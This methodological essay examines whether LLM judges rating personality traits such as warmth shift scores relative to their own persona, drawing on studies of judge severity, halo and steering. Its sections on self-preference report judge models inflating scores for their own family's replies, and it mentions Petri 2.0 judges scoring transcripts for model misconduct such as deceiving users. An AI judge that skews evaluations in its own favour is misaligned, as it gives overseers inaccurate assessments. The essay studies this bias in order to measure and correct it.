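Everything so far assumes that the character comes across as its author intended, which may not be true when a model writes the text. If a developer asks for a ruthless character and gets a mild score, the model may have written a mild character, so the score is not necessarily the judge's error.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, give good reason to take this possibility seriously. They had chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model then listed the ways each performance departed from the character and rated how serious they were. Each score started at 5, with points deducted for these departures and a small bonus added for longer performances.

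| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as with cruelty. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. Newer models may behave differently from the ones they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

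A poor portrayal can still be extreme. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers who probe each other for weaknesses, but it wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Its portrayal was less manipulative than the original characters but more openly hostile, so a judge could be right to give it an extreme hostility score.

This evidence is partly circular because a language model also did the scoring, but contrast does not easily explain the drop. A judge that exaggerated selfishness would rate even a softened egoist as quite selfish and deduct fewer points. A judge that rates characters too generously is a more plausible source of error, because it might miss real malice and mark the performance down as too kind. The scores do not show how human readers would see the villains.

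Human ratings of the same text can help distinguish a character that is milder than intended from a model that rates it inaccurately. Suppose a developer wants a character at −2 for warmth, which should score 20 on the human norm. The next table shows four possible results.

| People's average rating | Judge's rating | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | The text is milder than intended, and the judge is accurate |
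| 20 | 35 | The text is as cold as intended, and the judge is too generous |
| 20 | 0 | The text is as cold as intended, and the judge is fully anchored |
| 35 | 23.75 | The text is milder than intended, and the judge is half anchored (k = 0.5) |

Without the human ratings, the first two results look identical. The last result is the most misleading because the two errors nearly cancel out. The developer sees a score close to 20 and concludes that the character is cold enough, but readers find it only brisk.

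The judge's error depends only on its ratings and people's, not on what the developer asked for. Neither the people nor the judge should know which character the model was meant to play, because a label such as "villain" could influence the ratings. The comparison should cover many replies, including some that are only slightly cool. If every reply is extremely cold, both sets of ratings will cluster near 0 and the judge's error will look smaller than it is.

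Researchers can also have people write some of the cold replies, so that a model doesn't soften them. Dialogue from novels would also work, but a judge may recognize a famous villain and score the character's reputation instead of the dialogue. New replies from ordinary writers are safer, but people still need to rate them, because writers may also fail to sound cold.

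## Looking for the effect in existing ratings

Researchers who already have ratings from several model judges can look for persona anchoring without running the judges again. They only need to add each judge's own level of each trait (J), which is best measured by having people rate the judge's replies. They can then check whether a judge's errors on each trait follow its own level of that trait.

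### Which ratings can answer the question

The analysis works best with a crossed design, in which every judge rates every target on every trait. If one judge rated ticket clerks and another rated chatbots, their average warmth scores might differ only because the targets did, but a difference between judges who rated the same replies using the same prompt must come from the judges. Each judge should also rate each reply at least twice, to show how much its scores vary by chance. People should rate at least some of the replies, because comparing judges only with each other can't reveal an error they all share.

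Some existing datasets are nearly suitable. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an automated tool that tests how models behave in simulated situations, three judges from different companies scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested. However, each judge scored each transcript only once, and most of the scales measure misconduct, such as deceiving users, rather than personality.

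Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, had 27 models rate people in 1,104 short videos on the Big Five, using five levels from very low to very high. Crowd workers had already rated the same people, and the models chose the crowd's level between 36% and 64% of the time. The study mainly measures accuracy by exact matches and absolute errors, which don't show whether ratings are too high or too low, so researchers would need to calculate the average signed error for each model and trait, then compare it with J. The result might not apply to text, because the models could also see faces and gestures.

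### Separating severity from a shift on one trait

Educational researchers often analyze crossed ratings with the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the qualities of the thing rated from the habits of the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to study how nine language models rate hateful comments. A version for one personality trait is:

**log[P(c) ÷ P(c − 1)] = T − S − h(c)**

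P(c) and P(c − 1) are the probabilities that the judge gives a score of c and the next score down. T is the target's level of the trait, S is the judge's severity, and h(c) is how hard it is to reach score c rather than the one below. The two scores are equally likely when the right-hand side is 0, and the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely when it is 1. Raising S by 1 has the same effect as lowering T by 1, so a severe judge gives a warm reply the score that a lenient judge would give a cooler one. The model needs a small number of ordered scores, so researchers would first group a 0 to 100 scale into perhaps ten bands.

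To allow for a judge that is harsher on some traits than on others, researchers add a judge-by-trait term, D:

**log[P(c) ÷ P(c − 1)] = T − S − D − h(c)**

Persona anchoring predicts that D rises with J. A judge that is much warmer than most people should be especially severe about warmth.

The model can separate D from S only if each judge's D values average zero across the traits. If a judge is equally far above the human norm on warmth, caution and orderliness, for example, anchoring will lower all three scores by the same amount, which will look like severity in the analysis. Researchers can avoid this by including ratings of opposite traits, such as warmth and coldness, because severity moves both ratings in the same direction and contrast moves them in opposite directions.

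A large D alone is not evidence of anchoring, because a judge's interpretation of a question can produce one that has nothing to do with its persona. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated D for each combination of nine models and ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 estimates were statistically significant. Chance would produce about nine at the loosest threshold they mark. All nine models judged comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. Relative to that overall severity, they were more likely to call a comment hate speech but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly.

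How the analysis uses the human ratings also matters. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings from 17 small open models, to find out which summaries were hard for each group to judge. Which group had more difficulty depended on the quality being rated. By their measure, 75% of the ratings of factual consistency were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people.

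Separate models suit that question, but they would hide persona anchoring because each has its own zero point, so a shift shared by all the judges would not show up. Sachdeva and Boudol instead fixed each comment's hatefulness at its estimate from human ratings, then estimated the language models' severity on that scale. A test for anchoring should fix T in the same way.

### What each explanation predicts

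Suppose a judge is warmer, less blunt and more formal than the average person. Suppose also that people consider warmth good and bluntness mildly bad, and have no preference about formality. The table shows how each explanation would change the judge's scores.

| Explanation | Warmth | Bluntness | Formality | Targets affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Too low | Too low | Too low | All |
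| Contrast | Too low | Too high | Too low | All |
| Assimilation | Too high | Too low | Too high | All |
| Halo from a good impression | Too high | Too low | No change | Any that make a good impression |
| Halo from a bad impression | Too low | Too high | No change | Any that make a bad impression |
| Self-preference | Too high | Too low | No change | Only the judge's own family |

Low warmth scores fit three of these explanations. Adding bluntness rules out severity, and only formality then separates contrast from a bad impression.

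In this invented example, three judges and a panel of people rate the same replies on two traits. Each judge adds 15 points per standard deviation of a trait. Each error is a judge's average score minus the panel's.

| Judge | J for warmth | J for formality | Warmth error | Formality error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +1.0 | −19 | −16 |
| B | +1.5 | −1.0 | −9 | +6 |
| C | +0.5 | −0.5 | −8 | −2 |

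Judge A looks severe, and B seems to have a problem only with warmth. Severity changes both of a judge's errors equally, so subtracting the formality error from the warmth error removes it. The result is −3 for A, −15 for B and −6 for C, and the same subtraction for J gives 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0. For all three judges, the difference in error is −6 points per standard deviation of the difference in J, so k is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4, which is partial anchoring. Removing anchoring from the original errors leaves 10 points of severity for A, none for B and 5 for C.

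If severity were the only problem, all three differences would be zero. Assimilation would make them positive. A halo effect is harder to rule out, because bad impressions of the replies could have lowered A, B and C's warmth ratings by 3, 15 and 6 points, and severity or leniency could explain all the formality errors. This explanation fits perfectly, but only because it has six adjustable numbers for six errors.

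Ratings of casualness, the opposite of formality, would show whether the errors came from severity alone or partly from anchoring. If A's formality error came from severity alone, A would also score casualness 16 points too low. With partial anchoring, its casualness error would be −10 + 6 = −4. B's casualness error would be +6 with severity alone and −6 with partial anchoring. Real ratings would be much noisier than this, and three judges would be far too few.

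### How large ordinary severity is

Differences in severity between judges can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below them. That 219-point range equals about 22 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost exactly the shift from full anchoring in the earlier examples. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

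| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences in severity between judges | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Chance variation when a judge repeats a rating | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular topics | 1.0% |

Trained people differ much less in severity than models do. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15% to 33%. A gap across 11 models will be larger than one between two people, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair. Essay grading isn't personality rating, so these figures show only that it is possible for a judge to score warmth 20 points too low without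 having a neutral point of its own.

Severity can also change when a company updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A dataset that labels both models' ratings "Claude" would therefore mix two quite different levels of severity.

Even the tone of a prompt can change a model's ratings. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models to score from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. The scoring instructions stayed the same, but the surrounding text ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential. With a neutral prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored passages an average of 0.54 points higher than people did. Its scores were lower, and closer to people's, when the prompt was very rude or very deferential.

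DeepSeek was the only judge with such a clear pattern, and most of the others changed little. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone may not have caused the whole change. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with people much less after one deferential wording, but not after two equally polite ones. Researchers who combine ratings from several prompts should therefore estimate a separate severity for each prompt as well as each judge.

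A single severity figure may not describe a judge well either. The models in Sunkavalli's study scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a person happened to overrate, so a second rating will tend to be lower even if the second rater is fair. Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and measuring the models' errors against another person's. The models still pulled scores towards the middle on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they pushed scores away from the middle on the fourth.

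A judge that pulls every score towards the middle could easily be mistaken for one that shows contrast. If most of the targets are warm assistants, it will rate their warmth too low on average. It would also rate cold characters as too warm, whereas an anchored judge would rate them as too cold, so the dataset needs targets from both ends of the scale.

### Separating family preference from real differences

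If a judge rates its own company's chatbot as the warmest, that chatbot may actually be the warmest. Studies of self-preference have a similar problem, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be choosing the better ones. Three of these studies, all from 2026, found useful ways to deal with it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose between pairs of replies, with no model judging its own. The researchers measured family preference by comparing how often different judges chose the same family. A more obvious measure compares how often a judge chooses its own family with how often it chooses the others, but they found that this correlated at 0.95 with how good each family's replies were. The last column below applies this second measure to the same data.

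| Family being judged | Chosen by its own family's judge | Chosen by the other judges | Difference between judges (points) | Own judge's preference over other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

By the obvious measure, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair. In fact, both judges gave their own family the same boost of 7.6 points. Yi's replies were weaker, so its judge chose them only about half the time even with the boost. (Rounding explains why Llama's difference appears as 3.4 and not 3.3.)

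Two people also compared some of the replies without knowing which models had written them. When Awuni and colleagues added these judgments to their statistical model, the family effect barely changed. The two people agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

Another approach is to use criteria that a computer can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether replies met requirements such as containing no commas or passing a software test. They counted only the cases where a reply had failed a requirement, and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the judge's error rate for its own replies by its error rate for replies from unrelated models, so a judge that was equally lenient to all models would get a ratio of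 1.

On the coding tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but when the problems were grouped by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Some judges showed no self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also studied conversations about health, where many of the criteria were subjective. After they removed each judge's average error, GPT-5 still scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, so it may also affect ratings of warmth. However, they measured error against a majority vote of five models, which could have made the same errors.

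*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that two other models had scored as about equally good. It measured how often a judge chose its own reply regardless of the order, then subtracted how often it chose a given reply when neither was its own. The two rates were 74% and 43% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a strong preference for itself, and 19% and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preference for other models. Of the 20 judges, eight favored their own replies, nine favored other models' replies, and three had almost no bias. Self-preference therefore doesn't necessarily raise a judge's scores for its own family.

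All three studies cancel out any error that a judge makes equally for every target. This is the right way to isolate self-preference, but it also removes persona anchoring, which shifts every target by the same amount. Researchers looking for anchoring need to keep that shared error. They can handle self-preference by excluding ratings in which the judge and target come from the same family, or by adding a separate term for those ratings.

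### Too little difference between judges

The invented example worked because the three judges had clearly different personas. Real assistants may be too similar for the same test. If every judge has a J of about +1.5 for warmth and scores warmth too low, the cause could be anchoring or anything else the judges share, such as how they interpret the word "warm". Evidence for anchoring would be larger errors from warmer judges, so the judges need to differ in warmth.

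Suppose a researcher has ten judges, and each one's errors also vary by 5 points for reasons unrelated to its persona. The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly 5 divided by the product of J's standard deviation and the square root of the number of judges. If J has a standard deviation of 1 across the judges, the standard error is 5 ÷ (1 × √10) ≈ 1.6 points. If J's standard deviation is only 0.2, the standard error is 7.9 points, which is too imprecise to tell half anchoring from none when full anchoring has an effect of 15 points per standard deviation. Bringing the standard error back down to 1.6 points would take 250 judges.

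Nobody appears to have measured how much J varies among commercial assistants. Adding more judges from the same few companies may not help much, since Maiya and colleagues found that models trained towards the same character can end up with very similar preferences.

Judges with unusual personas would be more useful, such as models trained to play blunt or eccentric characters, or assistants whose default manners clearly differ. The small models in Maiya and colleagues' study differed in formality and excitability before their shared training, so those traits may vary more between judges than warmth does.

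Unusual judges may also be less capable. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found a correlation of 0.52 between general ability and severity, so more capable models tended to be less ready to rate text as hateful. If the blunt judges in a dataset were also the least capable, their errors could come from low ability rather than bluntness. Researchers should compare judges of similar ability or control for ability in the analysis. Changing the persona of a single judge avoids this problem but requires new ratings.

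### Traits with no good end

Developers train assistants to have traits that people like, which makes assimilation hard to distinguish from halo. A warm, patient and careful judge will rate people as too warm, too patient and too careful whether it assimilates or just rates everyone favorably. If J and desirability correlate at 0.9 across the traits in a dataset, separating their effects takes about five times as many traits as it would if they were uncorrelated.

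Existing ratings can make this worse if the judge scored all the traits in a single reply. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges grade five aspects of the same essays, first together, then in separate requests. Separate requests roughly halved the typical halo, measured as the correlation between a judge's scores that differences between the essays didn't explain. A dataset with a separate request for each trait is therefore a better place to look for anchoring.

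The most useful traits are those where the judge differs from most people but neither end of the scale is more desirable. Formality, playfulness and a preference for abstract over concrete language are plausible candidates, but researchers should first ask people how desirable each end is in the setting under study. For example, formality may be neutral in a chat about films but clearly desirable in a letter from a bank.

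Mildly undesirable traits that assistants have would also help tell these explanations apart. Wordiness is a good candidate, if human ratings confirm that the judge is wordier than most people. A judge that assimilates would rate ordinary people as wordier than they are, while one that rates everyone favorably would rate them as less wordy than they are. A judge that contrasts would also rate them as less wordy, but it would rate them as colder than they are too, which general favorability would not explain.

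## Changing the judge's persona to test the effect

Commercial assistants may be too alike for a comparison between judges to reveal persona anchoring. A researcher could instead change the persona of a single judge. The judge scores a set of replies for warmth, the researcher makes the judge colder, and it scores the same replies again. The replies, the scale and the underlying model stay the same, so any consistent shift in the scores must come from the change to the judge. If persona anchoring occurs, the colder judge should give higher warmth scores, because its neutral point has moved down.

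No published study appears to have run this experiment with personality ratings. Huang and Hadfi (2025) came close in *Beyond Self-Reports*. They used GPT-4o to create 100 characters, each with an assigned Big Five profile, and had 15 GPT-4o observers talk to each character and then rate it. The observers had a name, an age, a gender and a relationship to the character, such as cousin or coworker, but no assigned personality. Giving them personalities would nearly turn the study into this experiment. But each observer rated its own conversation, and a cold observer might provoke colder replies, so all the observers would also need to rate the same transcripts.

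### Estimating k from two personas

Suppose the unaltered judge has a warmth level of +1.5 and gives a set of replies an average score of 35. The researcher then lowers the judge's warmth to −0.5, and the average for the same replies rises to 47. The earlier formula includes the term −bkJ, where J is the judge's own level. J has fallen by 2 and the average has risen by 12, so bk = 12 ÷ 2 = 6. If b = 15, then k = 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4, which puts the neutral point 40% of the way from the average person to the judge.

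This calculation needs two sets of human ratings. People rate the judge's own replies before and after the change, which gives J. They also rate the target replies, which gives b, the number of points by which the judge's scores differ between replies that people place one standard deviation apart. If b is 10 instead of 15, k is 0.6.

One unaltered judge can't yield k without human ratings, because nobody would know how warm the replies really were. An average of 35 fits any value of k:

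| k | Average warmth of the replies that would explain a score of 35 | Predicted score after the judge becomes colder |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.75 | 20 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 35 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 47 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 65 |

Human ratings of the replies would not be enough to distinguish anchoring from severity without a change in the judge's persona. If people placed the replies at −0.4, a judge with the human norm should average 44, but either anchoring or severity could explain why the actual average is 9 points lower.

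The two averages can also be misleading. Suppose the judge uses the human norm and the replies are at −1, but the cold persona makes the judge less sensitive to differences, so that b drops from 15 to 3. The average would again rise from 35 to 47, without any anchoring. The set should therefore include some warm replies, because anchoring would raise their scores by 12 points too, while a drop in b would lower them towards 50.

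The number of replies matters less than how accurately the researcher can measure J. If the change in score varies between replies with a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 replies give a standard error of 0.7 points. But if the true change in J could be anything from 1.7 to 2.3, k could be anything from 0.35 to 0.47. The researcher still needs more than a few replies, because individual scores are noisy.

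Everything about the rating except the judge's persona should stay fixed. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) reports that the results of direct judging changed with the judge model, a switch from a 5-point to a 7-point scale, and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

### Three ways to make a judge colder

A persona prompt is the easiest method and works with any chat model, but the model may just act out a harsh rater. Cold people in fiction are often severe critics, so a model playing a cold character may give low scores because the part seems to call for them. It could also play someone who finds everybody else soft, which would raise the warmth scores and look exactly like anchoring. Neither performance would show how the model rates people in its default persona. The prompt should therefore describe only how the character speaks, with no mention of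 judging, high standards or other people's faults.

Fine-tuning can change the judge's persona without a persona instruction in the rating prompt. A researcher could use a method like that of Maiya and colleagues to train one warm and one reserved version of the same model. But further training can also change how well a model follows a rating scale or which numbers it gives most often. The two versions should be trained on equal amounts of text on the same topics, with no ratings in it. The main comparison should be between these two versions, because comparing either one with the original model would mix the effect of the persona with the effect of extra training.

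Steering changes the model's internal activity and requires an open model. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, had models write replies that showed a trait and others that showed its opposite. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector. Adding a multiple of this vector at a middle layer pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away. A researcher could change a judge's warmth in small steps by varying the multiple. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) first rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the steps more comparable across layers and models.

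Steering a judge to be colder might also make it worse at judging, because steering can damage a model as well as change its manner. In an example from *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a model steered at a multiple of 2 wrote a fluent reply, but at 10 it repeated one question over and over. A judge model still counted the repetitive reply as showing the intended behavior, so researchers have to check fluency separately. In an example from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), steering a model towards an "arbiter" persona made it stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B as it answered school questions, pushing it towards the opposite of any of their seven traits lowered the quality of its answers. Failures across their models included invented evidence and contradictions.

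Steering may also cause a problem specific to ratings. A model might use similar representations for its own coldness and the coldness of a text it reads. If so, adding a "cold" vector while the judge reads a reply could make the reply seem colder to the judge, and the warmth scores would fall as if the judge had assimilated. This is conjecture, but researchers could check it by adding the vector only after the judge has read the reply.

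### A judge without assistant training

A base model is another possible comparison, since it hasn't been trained as an assistant. If its J were 0 and k were 0.4, it should rate the replies in the example 44 on average, compared with the chat model's 35.

Getting usable scores from a base model is difficult because it continues documents and does not reliably follow a rubric. The researcher has to present the task as a document, such as a table of replies and warmth scores with the last score missing. A few completed rows would show the model what to write, but also where the middle of the scale is. The chat model needs the same rows for a fair comparison, and they could remove the anchoring that the researcher is trying to detect. Using only very warm and very cold replies as examples would reveal less about the middle.

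A base model isn't free of personas either. *The Assistant Axis* ran role-play responses through the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same main dimensions of character as in the chat version. A base model asked to continue a psychologist's notes might therefore rate as a psychologist, and one continuing a forum thread might rate as a forum user. Researchers would need to measure its J separately for each kind of document. Post-training also changes much more than a model's persona, so a difference between the base and chat versions would be weak evidence for anchoring.

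### What the nearest experiments found

Wu and Henriksson's study has the closest design, although its judges scored the quality of answers rather than personality. The researchers simulated 4,500 student answers to school questions and had three open models grade all of them from 0 to 1, first without steering and then with steering towards or away from each of seven traits.

| Judge | Average without steering | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
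|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | +0.029 (away from evil) | −0.028 (impolite) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | +0.023 (optimistic) | −0.030 (humorous) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233 (away from evil) | −0.101 (factual) |

Judges steered towards evil or impoliteness generally graded more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism graded more leniently. These shifts were only moderately consistent across models, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57. Within each model, a persona moved scores in much the same way for all types of simulated student, like the uniform shift in the formula. The effects were 2.5 to 3 times as large on English tasks as on science tasks, where the marking criteria leave less room for interpretation. A warmth scale with no descriptions probably leaves at least as much room for interpretation as the criteria for an English essay.

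This is good evidence that a judge's persona can affect its scores, but only indirect evidence for persona anchoring, which concerns the judge's own level of the trait it rates. Wu and Henriksson changed the judge's manner and had it score something else, so a general change in severity is enough to explain the results. Severity would also interfere with a test on warmth, because an impolite judge's severity would lower the scores while anchoring raised them. The largest shift in gpt-oss-20b equals about 23 points on a 0–100 scale, almost twice the 12 points in the earlier example.

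*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used persona prompts instead of steering. Five models scored how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3, either with no persona or with a persona high or low in one Big Five trait. Agreement with human labels was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On one dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.306 without a persona, 0.324 with low agreeableness and 0.266 with high agreeableness. Low agreeableness improved kappa in all 24 combinations of model, prompt format and dataset.

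Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models give high scores too readily, and that a disagreeable persona raises their threshold. This is plausible, but they report agreement and not average scores, so the results don't establish that the disagreeable judges were stricter. Besides describing a disagreeable manner, the prompt included the instruction to "show skepticism, offer critical analysis", which could improve a relevance judgment whatever the judge's personality. The researchers leave open whether particular words in the prompt caused the improvement.

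*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judge personas on a task with even less room for interpretation. Small models had to decide whether a student's answer matched the correct answer given in the prompt. The six personas included a strict academic reviewer and a lenient teacher. The judges either answered within 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) or had up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

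| Judge | Token limit | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10 | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8,192 | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 |

The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's short verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across all six personas. This is reassuring for grading against an answer key, but warmth ratings have no key, so the judge's persona could still affect them. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge passed wrong answers or failed right ones. The prompts also set grading standards directly. The strict reviewer had to lower the score when uncertain, and the lenient teacher had to give partial credit. Results from a model following these instructions therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a character.

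Allowing the models to reason made Phi-4-mini more sensitive to the personas and Llama less sensitive. A test of anchoring should therefore include runs with and without reasoning.

### Controls

A persona can change how severely a judge scores, so the experiment needs ratings and personas that separate severity from anchoring. The next table shows how a judge's average scores should change if k is 0.4 and b is 15 for every trait. The last row assumes a prompt that asks for strict scoring, mentions no persona, and lowers every trait score by 8 points.

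| Change to the judge | Warmth score | Coldness score | Formality score | Estimated word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth from +1.5 to −0.5 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Formality from +1.0 to −1.0 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| Strictness prompt without a persona | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The formality persona tests whether the warmth scores also move when the persona changes in some way other than warmth. The word count has a correct answer and isn't a social judgment, so it should stay the same unless the new persona has made the judge less capable. A score for how "long" a reply seems would be a worse choice, because a cold persona is often terse too, and a terse judge might rate length relative to its own replies.

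Real personas will probably combine several effects. If the colder judge were also 8 points stricter, its warmth scores would rise by 4, its coldness scores would fall by 20 and its formality scores would fall by 8. Half the difference between the warmth and coldness changes, (4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12, is the effect of anchoring, and their average, −8, is the effect of strictness.

This calculation fails if the persona acts out a dislike of everyone, which would lower warmth scores and raise coldness scores. If this dislike shifted scores by 12 points, it would exactly cancel the anchoring, and the researcher would see no change on either scale. The formality persona also helps here, because neither end of that scale is clearly better. If the two personas give different values of k, the value from the formality persona is more trustworthy.

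Human raters also need to confirm that the judge's manner changed. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) checked its steering using a model's rating of the trait, the activations' position along the trait vector, and the steered model's choices, such as how much money it shared. The first check would be circular here because the accuracy of such ratings is in doubt. The other two avoid that problem but do not measure J in human standard deviations. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates Big Five levels partly from activations, in about two hours of GPU time per model, but it also relies on scores from GPT-4.1-mini.

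Feng and colleagues provide a better pattern for the check, because they had three experts rate 200 responses independently of the model judges. In this experiment, people should rate the judge's replies without knowing which persona wrote them. They should also rate some of the judge's explanations for its scores, because a model can sound cold in conversation and return to its usual manner when asked for a number.

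### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Researchers should decide what would count against persona anchoring before they collect any scores. In the example, J changes by 2 and b is 15, so the expected shift is 30 × k points. A shift of less than 3 points in either direction would put k between −0.1 and 0.1, too small to matter for most uses. If people confirmed that the judge's manner had changed, and the confidence intervals for both warmth and formality lay within that range, the result would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The same result would not test the hypothesis if people couldn't tell the two versions of the judge apart.

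Some shifts would also count against the hypothesis. If a less formal judge gave lower formality scores and the controls showed no change in strictness, the judge would be assimilating, meaning that it moves scores toward its own level of the trait. If the formality persona moved warmth scores as much as the warmth persona did, or if the strictness prompt produced the same pattern as the cold persona, the judge's own level of the trait would not be needed to explain the results. A shift that appeared with persona prompts but not with fine-tuning or steering would suggest that the model had been role-playing a rater.

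Even a clear shift might apply only to characters that the model plays, so the unaltered judge needs its own test. Suppose a researcher gives the judge personas at −0.5, +0.5 and +2.5 for warmth, and the same replies average 47, 41 and 29. These scores fall on a straight line, which predicts an average of 35 for the unaltered judge, whose warmth is +1.5. If the unaltered judge instead averages 44, and people place the replies at −0.4, its neutral point is the human norm. The judge would then rate people relative to its persona when it plays a character, but not when it is the default assistant, which most researchers use.

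## Choosing prompts, anchors and judges that reduce the bias

Someone who needs usable warmth scores can correct a shifted neutral point without knowing whether persona anchoring or plain severity caused it. The easiest corrections change only the prompt. More reliable ones check the judge against fixed examples or people's ratings.

### Saying who is average

The simplest change is to name the reference population, such as "50 means as warm as the average British adult answering a stranger's question at work." Wording like this had a large effect on participants in Heine and colleagues' study. Without it, judges may also assume different populations. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, found a similar problem when nine language models placed Middle Eastern and North African political parties on scales from −10 to +10. The models disagreed most about parties' attitudes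 to the state's founding order. They agreed on the facts, but some took "founding order" to mean the regime a party had toppled, and others the regime it now defended.

Even when the prompt names the population, the judge still has to estimate how warm that population is. If it overestimates the average adult's warmth by half a standard deviation, every score will be 7.5 points too low on the scale used in earlier examples, where one standard deviation is 15 points.

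Describing each point on the scale by behavior leaves less to guess. A five-point scale for replies to routine questions might read:

| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Insults the person or shows contempt |
| 2 | Answers with open impatience, but no insult |
| 3 | Answers the question with no more than routine courtesy |
| 4 | Volunteers help or acknowledges the person's situation |
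| 5 | Also gives sustained attention to the person's feelings |

On this scale "No. Take the 14:40" scores 4, because it offers a later train. Many readers would still call it curt. The descriptions have made the score easier to reproduce by basing it more on what the reply does than on its tone, which may not be what the user wanted to measure. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a well-known problem that concrete questions about big concepts often make measurements more reliable but not more valid.

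The description of the scale's midpoint needs the most care, because an author who writes it from intuition, or asks a chat model to write it, may build another unexamined neutral point into the scale. It is safer to collect several dozen human replies to the same prompts, have people rate them, and describe what the replies near the average have in common.

The prompt should also let the judge answer "not enough evidence". Gara leaves a cell blank when a question doesn't apply to a party, because a zero would count the party as centrist. Nagao and colleagues' scale had no such option, so its midpoint includes both moderate speakers and speakers who revealed nothing.

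Written definitions change model ratings. When Gara added them to a prompt that had none, scores moved by an average of 1.8 points on the 21-point scale, and the average gap between two raters fell from 2.81 points to 2.50. He argues that an arbitrary shift in scores would not have brought independent raters closer together. The smaller gap is reasonable evidence that the definitions made the scale clearer, but it doesn't show that they put the midpoint in the right place. A prompt that described the average person as very warm could also make judges agree more closely while making all their scores too low.

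### Testing the anchors for each trait

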